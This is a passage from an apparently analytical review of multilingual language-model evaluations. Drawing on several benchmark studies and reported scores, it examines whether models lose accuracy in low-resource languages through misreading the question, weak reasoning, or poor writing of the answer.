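When the models answered in English, they got about 13% of the Yorùbá questions right, still 7 points below their score on the English questions. To lose those 7 points, the models must have either misread the Yorùbá questions or understood them but failed to retrieve facts learned in English. Weak writing in Yorùbá can't explain the gap because the answers were in English, and missing knowledge can't explain it because the models produced the same facts when asked in English.

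One example is a question about the age range of the women interviewed for the survey, which was 15 to 49 years. All eight models got it right in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. The Yorùbá answer, *Odun 15 si 49*, takes very little Yorùbá to write. The four models that got the Yorùbá question wrong could answer it in English, and they could almost certainly have written the Yorùbá answer. Afolabi and colleagues are right that translating the answer wouldn't help here, but translating the question might.

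The English-answer run left out the British and American questions, which had much more room for an effect, since the models averaged about 50% on them in English and 27% in Yorùbá. But English answers probably would not have recovered much of that loss. The questions are the same apart from the country, and most of the answers are again figures, so the loss probably comes mostly from reading or retrieval too.

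N-ATLaS, one of the smaller models, gives another reason to doubt that good writing produces good answers. It is a version of Llama 3 with extra training in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Its developers' human evaluation rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá, but it scored lower on the Nigerian questions in Igbo (6%) than in Yorùbá (8%) or Hausa (12%). These differences are small on 100 questions, but they don't suggest that the model answers better in the language it writes better.

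A better test of the writing step would use facts that models know and that have to be expressed in words. Afolabi and colleagues have already found some. When they asked Claude Opus 5 in English about all 54 African countries, it got 95.8% of the questions on culture and 97.7% of those on politics right, but only 26.0% of those on statistics. Asking the culture and politics questions in Yorùbá, and requesting answers in both Yorùbá and English, would avoid the floor almost entirely.

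### Cultural questions in 15 African languages

*Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test, but without English answers to questions in African languages. Native speakers of 15 African languages wrote roughly 7,500 question-and-answer pairs about photographs of local food, objects, places and customs, each in English and in their own language. Models answered the questions both by choosing from four options and by writing their own answers. The figures below are for written questions, though the study also tested spoken ones.

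| Accuracy (%), average over 15 languages | Options, English | Options, African language | Own words, English | Own words, African language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.7 | 76.3 | 37.8 | 38.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8 | 43.4 | 19.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 50.7 | 31.0 | 13.6 | 2.7 |

If writing in the language were a serious extra obstacle, scores should fall by a larger proportion when models answer in their own words than when they answer multiple-choice questions. Comparing the two fairly requires subtracting the 25% that a model would get on multiple choice by guessing. After that correction, Gemma kept 54% of its English performance on multiple choice and 37% when it had to write, as expected if writing made the task harder for it. Qwen kept 23% and 20%, so it read the language too poorly for writing to lower its scores much further. Gemini lost almost nothing in either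 format.

Gemma's extra loss can't all be attributed to writing, because removing the options also makes the fact harder to recall, and this added difficulty may be greater in an African language than in English. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, may also be less reliable in Oromo than in English.

Tonja and colleagues also didn't specify an answer language. Their prompt for written answers asks only for a word or short phrase, so a model could reply to an Amharic question in English. Gemma 3 12B seems to have done so. Its answers to Amharic questions shared almost no characters with the Amharic reference answers (2.5 out of 100 on a measure of overlap), but the grader accepted 22.8% of them. That is close to Gemma's 26.2% on the same questions in English, whereas its accuracy fell from 12.6% in English to 3.0% in Hausa. Gemma seems to have understood the Amharic questions and got most of its points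 by not writing Amharic. In Tigrinya, which uses the same script as Amharic, the overlap was even lower (0.9), but accuracy fell from 28.8% in English to 4.0%. If Gemma was answering in English there too, it didn't help, presumably because Gemma reads Tigrinya badly.

Tonja and colleagues conclude that language understanding is the dominant limitation, which seems at first to contradict Afolabi and colleagues. They base this on two control tests that need no African cultural knowledge: one on whether one sentence follows from another, and one on general exam questions. Scores dropped more from English to the African languages on these controls (10.5 to 46.8 points) than on the cultural questions (2.4 to about 20). But both drops compare languages, so neither measures how much cultural knowledge a model lacks. Missing cultural knowledge shows up in the English scores, where even Gemini answered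 only 37.8% of questions correctly when it had no options to choose from. The control tests also offer fixed options, so the drop on them reflects trouble with reading.

Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the type of fact tested. They argue that everyday culture is common in web text, so models know it and only have trouble expressing it, whereas models have mostly not learned official statistics. The claim about culture is doubtful, because the open models in the cultural test don't know the material especially well, and nothing in the test separates expression from comprehension. Both studies fit a simpler explanation, which is that models fail in African languages mainly because they lack the fact or can't read the question, and that writing the answer adds a smaller loss that neither study measured properly.

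### Working in English and translating back

When a model is weak in a language, some developers have it do the work in English. Beibitkhan (2026), in *Left Behind*, tested this with eight models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, under five conditions. In one, the models worked entirely in English. For Kazakh and Mongolian, they either answered directly in that language or translated the question into English, answered it in English, and translated the answer back. A grading model scored every final response for accuracy, fluency and completeness.

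| Average over eight models (% of maximum) | Total score | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90.7 | 78.5 |
| Kazakh, direct | 76.9 | 65.5 |
| Kazakh, through English | 77.2 | 67.1 |
| Mongolian, direct | 74.0 | 62.7 |
| Mongolian, through English | 74.6 | 64.8 |

The detour through English recovered about an eighth of the lost accuracy. This result doesn't test whether weak writing masks ability, because the model still had to write its final answer in Kazakh or Mongolian. If writing were the only weakness, one would expect the detour to have no effect. It can, however, improve the reasoning that comes before the answer. It seems to have done so slightly for Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, which together gained 2.2 points of total score in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian, and not at all for the five models that Beibitkhan classes as English-first, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. With 50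 questions per condition, even the gain of 4.3 is uncertain.

The procedure produced an English answer to every question at its second step. Grading those answers too would have shown how many correct answers became wrong in the final translation.

One outlier, Aya Expanse, also distorts the averages. It scored 82.3% in English, 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian. It often wrote Kyrgyz, a related language, instead of Kazakh, and its Mongolian was garbled. Without Aya, the average gap with English shrinks from 13.8 points to about 6 for Kazakh and from 16.7 to 8 for Mongolian. Aya's total of 4.7% in Mongolian means it got hardly any marks for fluency, so the other seven models must have received at least 98% of the available fluency marks. Almost all of their 8-point loss was therefore in accuracy and completeness.

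Broken grammar and answers in the wrong language can't have lowered these seven models' scores much. But a fluent sentence can still contain the wrong Mongolian term for a concept the model got right in English, and the grader would count that as an accuracy error. Aya is the only model here whose writing was clearly bad enough to hide what it could do, but its results don't show whether it also misread the questions.

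### Longer answers

Most of these tests ask for a word, a number or a few sentences. Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, looked at longer responses. They asked five models 20 questions in six languages. The questions were the kind people bring to chatbots, such as how to sleep better or prepare for a job interview. A grading model gave lower marks to responses in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than to those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

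To check whether the grader was simply biased against Hindi, the researchers used a separate model to translate some of the English responses into Hindi and some of the Hindi responses into English. The responses originally written in English still scored better, even when the grader read them in Hindi. Translation can fix clumsy grammar but can't add a step missing from the advice, so the original Hindi responses must have been worse in content as well as style.

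That doesn't explain why the Hindi responses contained less. The models read and wrote English for one set of responses and Hindi for the other. They may have understood less of the Hindi questions, or drawn on different knowledge. They may also have had good advice available but written a thinner version because a fuller one was harder to express in Hindi. That would be a production failure, and translating the finished text couldn't restore what was left out. Requesting English responses to the Hindi questions, then translating those into Hindi, would separate these possibilities.

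### When an English answer should help

The four steps described at the start give a simple estimate of what a model gains by answering in English, provided that the answer language doesn't affect how well it reads and solves the question:

gain = share understood × share of those solved × (share written and credited in English − share written and credited in L)

The gain is small if either the product of the first two terms or the difference in brackets is small. Both were small for the Nigerian statistics. In Yorùbá, the models got about 13.1% right with English answers and 11.2% with Yorùbá answers, so they got about 85% as many right when they had to write in Yorùbá. If the same proportion held on a test where they could answer 70 questions out of 100, answering in English would add about 10 points instead of 1.9. The Yorùbá result is too uncertain to support such a forecast, and the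 Hausa result went the other way, but the calculation shows how a sizeable loss could look negligible when scores are very low.

The bracket depends on what the model has to write. It is close to zero for option letters, numbers, and names that are the same in both languages. It should be larger for terms that need translating or changing into another script, and largest for explanations. Length can also matter because models usually need more tokens for Telugu than for the same content in English, and testers often cap the number of tokens. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal language features, 78.8% of Telugu responses and 36.8% of Bengali ones reached the 512-token limit. Some of those responses may already have contained the answer, but a response cut off before its conclusion loses a point that a shorter English response could have earned.

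How much it helps to let a model answer in English also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no gap to close on the African cultural questions, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B read the languages too poorly for an English answer to help much. It should help most for models in between that read a language much better than they write it, as Gemma 3 12B seems to do with Amharic.

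## How much of the gap comes from misreading the question

Letting a model answer in English helps only with questions it has understood. Apart from weak writing, the main possible cause of low scores is that the model misreads the question, and the English answers to Yorùbá questions about Nigeria already suggested this. A more direct test is to give the model a correct English translation of the question and count how many of its errors disappear.

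### Supplying a correct reading

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, ran this test on reasoning models, which write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before their final response. When no language was specified for the trace, these models wrote most of it in English whatever the language of the question, and often returned to the question's language for the final response. In one case, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote in its trace that a Swahili problem about oranges was confusing, ignored the condition that one orange was bad, and answered incorrectly.

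The researchers used two interventions. In the first, they wrote the opening of the trace themselves, stating that the model understood the question as follows and then giving the test's own English version. The model continued from there, with the Swahili original still in its prompt. In the second, they took the answer from the trace instead of the final response, so a mistake made while writing the Swahili response no longer lowered the score.

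Qwen3-4B's scores in Swahili on Polymath-Low, a set of 125 school-level mathematics problems in each language, were:

| Accuracy (%) | Answer from final response | Answer from trace |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili question only | 29.3 | 31.7 |
| English translation supplied | 88.0 | 90.1 |

The model's best language was English, at 96.5%, so the gap to explain is 67.2 points. The value of one intervention can depend on whether the other is already in place, just as the invented model A lost 8 points to comprehension by one comparison and 5 by another. Kang and colleagues therefore used a Shapley decomposition, which averages an intervention's effect over the two possible orders. Write S₀ for the score with no intervention, S_U with the translation, S_T with the answer from the trace, and S_UT with both. Then

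comprehension = ½ × [(S_U − S₀) + (S_UT − S_T)]

production = ½ × [(S_T − S₀) + (S_UT − S_U)]

reasoning = gap − comprehension − production

with any negative value for comprehension or production set to zero. For Swahili this gives

comprehension = ½ × [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = ½ × (58.7 + 58.4) ≈ 58.6

production = ½ × [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = ½ × (2.4 + 2.1) ≈ 2.3

reasoning ≈ 67.2 − 58.6 − 2.3 ≈ 6.4 (before rounding)

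On these figures, misreading accounts for 87% of the gap and writing for 3%. For the English questions, the added opening only repeats the question, and accuracy fell from 96.5% to 95.2%, so the Swahili gain must have come from the translation and not from restating the problem.

Translation errors may inflate the comprehension figure. Polymath-Low shares problems with MGSM, in which some translations changed the meaning. If a Swahili problem is mistranslated, adding the English version corrects the error, and the method counts the gain as better comprehension. The split between comprehension and reasoning may also be unclear, because "reasoning" is whatever gap remains after the two interventions. In German, Qwen3-4B scored 8.5 points below its English score, and the same formulas assign about 2 points to comprehension, none to production and the rest to reasoning. It would be odd for the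 model to reason worse, in English, about a problem it had just read in English. The remaining gap could instead come from a German text that contradicts the English one beside it.

### Other models and harder problems

Applying the formulas to the Swahili scores of the other models in the main experiments gives a similar division, with a much smaller gap in the larger models:

| Points, rounded | Swahili accuracy (%) | Gap to best language | Comprehension | Production | Reasoning |
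|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7 | 83 | 66 | 6 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 67 | 59 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 35 | 32 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73 | 22 | 19 | 0 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79 | 17 | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Comprehension accounts for 79% to 91% of the gap in Qwen models of every size, and a little over half in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The results for Telugu are less extreme than those for Swahili. Qwen3-4B's gap in Telugu was 26.6 points, of which about 18 came from comprehension and 1 from production.

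Results were similar on harder mathematics. On the competition problems of Polymath-High, Qwen3-4B's accuracy averaged 85% of its accuracy in its best language before the translation and 95% after it. Kang and colleagues also measured how well five models translated from each of ten languages into English, and found a correlation of 0.95 between translation quality and the models' relative mathematics scores. That fits the misreading explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the intervention, because a model that translates well from Swahili has probably seen more Swahili and so should also write it better.

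### Why production had so little room to fail

The 2.3 points are a fair estimate of what Qwen3-4B loses by writing a number at the end of a Swahili response, but they are weak evidence of what it would lose by explaining something in Swahili. The grading program checked for the right number, so a model could surround it with broken Swahili and still be marked correct. Kang and colleagues also used MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice science test, which requires even less writing. The models did not always write their final responses in the language of the question, particularly on the harder mathematics, so they sometimes skipped the step that the second intervention was supposed to test.

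Even so, the smallest model lost points at this step. With the English translation supplied, Qwen3-1.7B had the right answer in its trace for 79.5% of the Swahili problems but in its final response for only 67.7%, a loss of 11.8 points. Without the translation it lost only 1.1 points, because it had found the right answer to just 8.3% of the problems. In both cases, it lost roughly one in seven of the right answers it had found. Poor comprehension had hidden a production problem, through the same floor effect that made the Nigerian results hard to interpret. In Telugu the model lost 5.6 points with the translation, and in the better-resourced languages it lost close to none.

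A larger comparison also suggests that asking for short answers doesn't completely avoid the problem. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) gave open models school mathematics problems in 15 languages and told them, in the language of the problem, to put the final number inside a box command. The models did so in 94.5% of responses in German and 77.1% in Marathi, and a response without a readable answer scored zero. The missing boxes might come from a failure of writing or from misreading the instruction, and the counts don't distinguish between the two.

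### Reading in one language and answering in English

da Silva and Eicher, who keep every answer in English, used 150 articles that human translators had put into many languages, taken from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The models answered questions about an article in English, in Portuguese or in one of 16 other languages. The questions were always in English too, so the study measures how well models read a text, and says nothing directly about misread questions.

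The score was Token-F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer:

Token-F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

A four-word answer that shares three words with a six-word reference answer scores 0.6. On questions that required some inference, five recent models averaged 0.456 when the article was in English and 0.078 less, or about 17%, when it was in one of the 16 languages. da Silva and Eicher call this difference the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap. The gap was smallest for GPT-5.6 Terra (0.062) and largest for Claude Sonnet 5 (0.101), which also had the best score in English.

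Surprisingly, the score also fell by 0.061 in Portuguese, a language these models should read very well. The 16 languages lost only about 0.016 more. Wording probably explains a good part of the Portuguese drop. The reference answers came from the English articles, so a model that reads the English article can reuse its exact words, while one that reads the Portuguese article has to translate and may pick a synonym. Aya lost its point for a similar reason when it wrote *idioma* instead of *lengua*, but here the problem can make good reading look like poor reading.

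The results by question type fit this explanation. The drop was 0.242 on questions about a detail stated in the text, where the exact words matter most, and 0.044 on questions about an article's purpose or main argument. On questions that the models could answer with a fixed category, such as "not stated", accuracy fell by 0.024, though this figure is on a different scale, so the comparison is rough. If wording lowers scores about as much in the 16 languages as in Portuguese, 0.016 is a more believable estimate of the extra misreading in those languages than 0.078.

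Languages also differed widely around the average of 0.016. The loss beyond Portuguese was 0.059 for Ayacucho Quechua, 0.048 for Aymara and 0.043 for Fon, a language of Benin. Swahili did better than Portuguese by 0.016. That result contrasts sharply with Qwen3-4B's 29.3% on the Swahili mathematics problems, and the obvious difference is that the models tested here are some of the strongest of 2026.

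For the hardest languages, even the larger figure may understate the misreading. In a small control, four of the models answered 36 of the questions without any article and scored 0.285, presumably from general knowledge and hints in the questions. Adding the article raised the score by 0.147 in English, 0.087 in Portuguese and 0.006 in Fon. The models got almost nothing from the Fon text, but they could answer enough without it to hide this in their score.

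Human ratings give some evidence that models read less-resourced languages worse, but hardly any evidence of how much worse. da Silva and Eicher recruited native English speakers to judge the English answers, and 177 passed the quality checks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.072 on whether an answer was adequate and 0.154 on whether it contained the required facts. Choosing between two answers from the same model worked better. In 85 of 138 clear choices (61.6%), the raters preferred the answer the model gave after reading the better-resourced language.

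### Most errors and most of the gap

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* seems to contradict all this. The researchers hand-sorted the errors that Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a far larger relative of Qwen3-4B, made in 11 languages. On MT-AIME24, a translated set of competition mathematics problems, most errors were slips in calculation or faulty reasoning steps, and none in French, Russian or Thai came from misunderstanding the question. On INCLUDE, a multiple-choice test of regional knowledge, most errors were missing or wrong facts, which made up over 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese.

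Kang and colleagues broke down the gap between a language and the model's best language, while the error analysis broke down all wrong answers, including those to problems the model would also get wrong in English. Competition mathematics produces many such errors, and a better reading of the question probably wouldn't fix them.

In Kang's data for Qwen3-4B on Polymath-High, misreading the question explains most of the gap between Swahili and English but only a minority of the Swahili errors. The model got 28.8% of the Swahili problems right and 53.9% of the English ones. Comprehension accounts for 21.5 of the 25.1 points between them, or 86% of the gap. But the model got 71.2% of the Swahili problems wrong, and supplying the translation corrected 21.6 points of that, or 30% of the errors.

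Language and model size explain much of the rest. Both studies include Thai. With Qwen3-14B, a translation corrected only 1.8 of the 44.5 points of error on the Thai problems in Polymath-High, or about 4%. It is not very surprising that a model with many times as many parameters showed no misreading in Thai, especially since the 2024 competition had only 30 problems and a strong model gets few of them wrong. It would be a mistake to extend that result to Hausa or Amharic, because in the same paper's round-trip translation test, the same model passed on only 0.5% of texts that went through Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic.

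A smaller worry is that a person sorting the errors could reasonably label a misreading as faulty reasoning, because a model that misreads a word and drops a condition leaves a solution with a step missing. INCLUDE's questions are written separately for each language, so there is no matching English score and no gap to divide. The most useful sample to sort by hand would be the questions that a model gets right in English and wrong in the tested language.

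### What predicts how well a skill carries over

If scarce text causes misreading, the gap should be smaller in languages with more text and for larger models. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested both predictions. They turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, had native speakers translate the templates with help from language models, and generated 20 versions of each in 15 languages. Because the numbers change, a model can't do well by remembering published answers. The researchers ran 35 open models on the problems, some of them both with and without reasoning.

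They then fitted a logistic model, in which the log of the odds of solving a problem is a weighted sum of features of the model and the language, plus terms for how hard each template is and how each model and language deviates from the prediction. The weights for the main features, each for a change of one standard deviation except for reasoning, which is simply on or off, were:

| Feature | Weight | Effect on the odds of a right answer |
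|---|---|---|
| Model size (about 3.6 times as many parameters) | 1.77 | multiplied by 5.9 |
| Text in the language (about 7 times as many web pages) | 0.77 | multiplied by 2.2 |
| Reasoning switched on | 0.67 | multiplied by 2.0 |
| Grammatical distance from English | −0.25 | multiplied by 0.8 |

On this model, a system with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. Greater size and reasoning both narrowed the gap between languages with a lot of text and those with little. Greater size did not narrow the gap for languages whose grammar is far from English. That gap is hard to interpret because those languages also take more tokens to write, and the study could not fully separate the effects of grammar and token count.

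These features explained 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how particular models did in particular languages. A tester can therefore predict fairly well that Marathi will be harder than German, but will have trouble predicting which model will do unexpectedly badly in Estonian.

Enevoldsen and colleagues also looked for the step where the loss occurs. Each template comes with a worked solution, so a program could check whether a response contained the numbers from the problem, then the intermediate results, then the final answer. The effect of having more text in a language grew from 0.32 at the first check to 0.45 at the second and 0.77 at the third. They conclude that the gap builds up at every stage, not only when the model parses the problem.

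This conflicts less with Kang's result than it appears to, because a model can copy a number out of a problem without understanding it. If the model that computed 3 × 12 kittens instead of 3 × 7 had mentioned the 7 anywhere in its response, it would have passed the first check and failed the later ones. When a model has all the numbers but misreads the relation between them, the result would look exactly like a loss that builds up during the solution. Supplying a correct translation is a much better test of whether the model understood the problem.

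### When a translated question helps

Translating the question is the obvious remedy for misreading, but it takes time and can introduce errors, so a developer would want to do it only where the model needs it. Kang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict, from Qwen3-4B's internal state at the end of its trace, whether the model had misunderstood the question. The training examples of misunderstanding were problems that the model got wrong on its own but right with the translation. On Polymath-Low, the classifier averaged 85.5% accuracy across understood and misunderstood problems, compared with 71.7% for GPT-4.1-mini, which judged misunderstanding by reading the trace.

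In a procedure called Selective Translation, GPT-4.1 translates only the questions that the classifier flags. The model then starts again with the translation at the start of its trace.

| Qwen3-4B on Polymath-Low, accuracy (%) | No translation | Selective | All questions translated | Share translated under selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over ten languages | 81.1 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 19.3 |
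| Swahili | 29.3 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 86.4 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 37.9 |
| German | 88.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 3.7 |

Selective Translation gets most of the benefit with a fifth of the translations, mainly because it leaves questions in German and similar languages untranslated. In Swahili it translates nearly everything. On the science test the gain was smaller, from 72.7% to 74.3%, compared with 76.5% when every question was translated. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, supplies the missing reading ability, so these figures measure how much Qwen3-4B loses by reading poorly and don't suggest that it could have read the questions itself. They also help explain why going through English helped so little for most of the models that Beibitkhan tested in Kazakh, since translating the question can't recover much for a model that already reads the language well.

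In *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*, Mitra and Agrawal (2026) removed the production step almost completely. Their models had to give an option number immediately, without a reasoning trace in which to work out a translation. One test was Belebele, which asks the same questions about the same short passages in every language. The models saw it in the tested language, in English, or in both.

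| Accuracy (%) on Belebele | Tested language | English | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: English, French, Spanish, Hindi | 80.3 | 87.7 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-4B: Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 66.3 | 86.6 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-4B: Urdu, Yorùbá | 46.0 | 85.4 | 81.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: English, French, Spanish, Hindi | 81.3 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: Bengali, Afrikaans, Swahili | 68.9 | 65.2 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: Urdu, Yorùbá | 44.6 | 44.3 | 44.3 |

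English text removed nearly the whole gap for Qwen, which agrees well with Kang's result on a different kind of test, but it had no effect for Llama. Mitra and Agrawal take this as a sign that the benefit of translation depends on the model, but the Llama figures are questionable. Once the passage, question and options are all in English, it should hardly matter which language they came from, and for Qwen it didn't. Yet Llama scored 81.8% on the English text for one group of languages and 44.3% for another. Either the English versions differed in quality or something in the set-up kept Llama from using them, so its lack of improvement is poor evidence that translation doesn't help.

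In the column for both languages, adding the original text to the English lowered Qwen's score by 4 to 7 points in the two groups with less text, even though it removed no information. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, adding the original raised the score. Qwen answered 28.6% of the Urdu and Yorùbá questions correctly in the original, 35.9% in English and 44.6% with both. It isn't clear why the results differ. Translating only part of a question is also risky, because a model given an English question about a Yorùbá passage still has to find the answer in the Yorùbá.

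Translation also helped with fact-checking, a more practical task. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026), two small models judged 190 claims in each of several languages against supplied evidence. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.0% in English, 24.7% in Greek and 17.9% in Romanian. When GPT-4o-mini first translated the claims into English, Llama's scores rose to 64.2% for Greek and 50.5% for Romanian. Qwen 2.5 7B, which scored 58.4% in English, gained less from translation, going from 46.8% to 51.1% for Greek and from 34.2% to 42.6% for Romanian.

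However, the scores are a weak measure of reading comprehension. Shah counted only "Refuted" as a correct verdict, because nearly all the claims are false and none is labelled "Supported". A model that reads Greek poorly may default to "Not Enough Evidence", and a translation may make it more likely to answer "Refuted". Because the set contains no true claims, the scores can't distinguish better comprehension from a greater tendency to answer "Refuted".

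## What happens when the model must reason in the tested language

In the tests by Kang and colleagues, where the models reasoned mostly in English, weak writing explained only a few points of the Swahili gap. A tester can also require the model to write its reasoning trace in Swahili. The model must then write long stretches of Swahili before it finds the answer, so weak writing can spoil the solution as well as the wording of the result, and lower the share of questions solved.

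A model's reasoning trace and final answer can be in different languages, and a test can specify the language of either or both. The training method *x1* (2026) teaches a model to reason in a language named in the prompt while answering in the language of the question. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) scores correctness, trace language and answer language separately, because a model can get any one of them right and the others wrong.

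### Native and English working in 2022

Researchers made this comparison before reasoning models existed. In *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) introduced MGSM, a set of 250 English school math problems with numerical answers. Professional translators put the problems into ten languages. The researchers gave GPT-3 and PaLM, then leading models from OpenAI and Google, up to six worked examples and varied the language of the reasoning steps. In a third version, they first translated the problem into English with Google Translate.

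| Accuracy (%) in 2022 | Working in the problem's language | Working in English | Problem translated, working in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, six well-resourced languages | 34.7 | 39.4 | 47.5 |
| GPT-3, Thai, Telugu, Bengali, Swahili | 7.2 | 13.9 | 40.7 |
| PaLM, six well-resourced languages | 47.9 | 52.3 | 56.3 |
| PaLM, Thai, Telugu, Bengali, Swahili | 44.9 | 46.8 | 51.2 |

These scores are out of date, since recent reasoning models get 90% or more in several well-resourced languages. In the four low-resource languages, reasoning in English raised GPT-3's score by 6.7 points, and translating the problem added another 26.8. GPT-3 misunderstood so many of the problems that reasoning in English could do little to help. PaLM understood them much better, and the effect of reasoning in English varied by language, raising its Swahili score by 9.2 points but lowering its Thai score by 3.2.

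### Forcing the trace into another language

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, measured what happens when reasoning models have to reason in a language other than English. Their test, XReasoning, combines MGSM with harder questions from AIME, a US mathematics competition, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. GPT-4o-mini translated the harder questions into MGSM's ten languages. The researchers tested six open models from two families, DeepSeek's Distilled-R1 and Skywork-OR1.

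The researchers first instructed each model to think in a given language. Then they also began its reasoning trace with a sentence in that language saying that the model would now think in it, and let the model continue. Other researchers call this language forcing. Because the final answer was a number or a letter, the trace was the only long text the model had to write.

| Instructed → forced (%) | AIME traces in the requested language | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | MGSM accuracy |
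|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1 1.5B | 49.0 → 86.6 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| Distilled-R1 7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| Distilled-R1 14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| Distilled-R1 32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 27.6 → 84.1 | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
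| Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

On the competition problems, forcing reduced the models' correct answers by between a third and about half. On the school problems, all but the smallest model lost a tenth or less, and the largest Distilled-R1 model gained slightly. Many traces were already in the requested language before forcing, so the drop probably understates the effect on the traces that did change language.

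The averages appear to cover all 121 combinations of question language and trace language, even an English question with a Telugu trace. They are therefore a poor guide for someone who asks in Bengali and wants to read the reasoning in Bengali. Given Bengali questions and a plain instruction to reason in Bengali, the 32B Distilled-R1 model wrote 98% of its AIME traces in Bengali, so it hardly needed forcing. The figure was 97% for Telugu but only 25% for Swahili, 9% for Japanese and 3% for French, so compliance doesn't simply follow the amount of text in a language. The model wrote in English when asked for French and mostly in Chinese when asked for Japanese.

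For the 7B Distilled-R1 model, Qi, Chen and colleagues give accuracy by question language for three trace languages. The figures here are for MGSM with a plain instruction:

| Accuracy (%) | Told to think in Japanese | Told to think in Thai | Told to think in Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | 71.6 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| Japanese questions | 50.0 | 38.9 | 20.1 |
| Thai questions | 49.3 | 50.0 | 20.4 |
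| Telugu questions | 22.5 | 21.7 | 24.4 |
| Swahili questions | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |

The model followed the instruction to use Telugu in about 95% of traces, compared with 59% for Japanese and 72% for Thai, so the last column best shows the effect of reasoning in a language other than English. Telugu traces more than halved its score on Thai questions. On Swahili questions, the trace language made almost no difference, presumably because the model can barely read Swahili.

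The researchers then trained this model on 100 worked solutions in one of the three languages. After the Telugu training, nearly all its traces were in Telugu, whatever the language of the question, and its GPQA score fell from 33.5% to 3.0%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so most responses must have ended without a readable answer. A cap of about 16,000 tokens may have contributed, because Telugu needs more tokens. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of a model that reasons in Greek, recommends setting such limits in words for this reason. After training on Thai, the MGSM score fell much less, from 47.9% to 36.7% with 100 examples and to 45.5% with 250.

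### Bad reasoning or bad Swahili

A model that answers wrongly after a Swahili trace may have misread the question, written a poor trace, or failed to use a good one. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by swapping traces between languages. They forced the 14B Distilled-R1 model to solve MGSM in each language, then attached the trace from one language to the same question in another and had the model answer immediately.

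The score depended mostly on the trace. Telugu questions with Chinese traces reached 87%, while Chinese questions with Telugu traces reached 40%. A finished trace usually contains the answer, so the model can copy the answer without understanding much of the question.

The researchers next translated the forced traces into English with Google Translate and repeated the swaps. Swahili and Telugu traces usually gave higher accuracy after translation. Some of them therefore contained useful reasoning that the model couldn't use in the original language. Google Translate may also have fixed garbled sentences, in which case part of the gain comes from better writing.

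Many Swahili traces were wrong, though. Accuracy was 33% when Swahili traces were attached to English questions, not much better than the 26% the model scored on the Swahili questions. The model wrote these traces in response to Swahili questions, so they include any misreading of those questions. The swaps therefore can't show how much of the lost accuracy came from having to write in Swahili.

*Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) removes the misreading by keeping the question in English and putting only the trace in another language. With traces in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Telugu, accuracy on the PolyMath mathematics problems was:

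| Accuracy (%), English question, low-resource trace | Low difficulty | Medium difficulty | High difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 62.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 13.2 | 3.2 |

Kang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B solved 96.5% of the low-difficulty problems and 53.9% of the high-difficulty ones when the problems were in English and it could reason as usual. The two set-ups differ, but not by enough to explain a fall from 53.9% to 1.2%. Since the model could read the questions and its answers were only numbers or short expressions, it must have lost accuracy while writing the reasoning trace.

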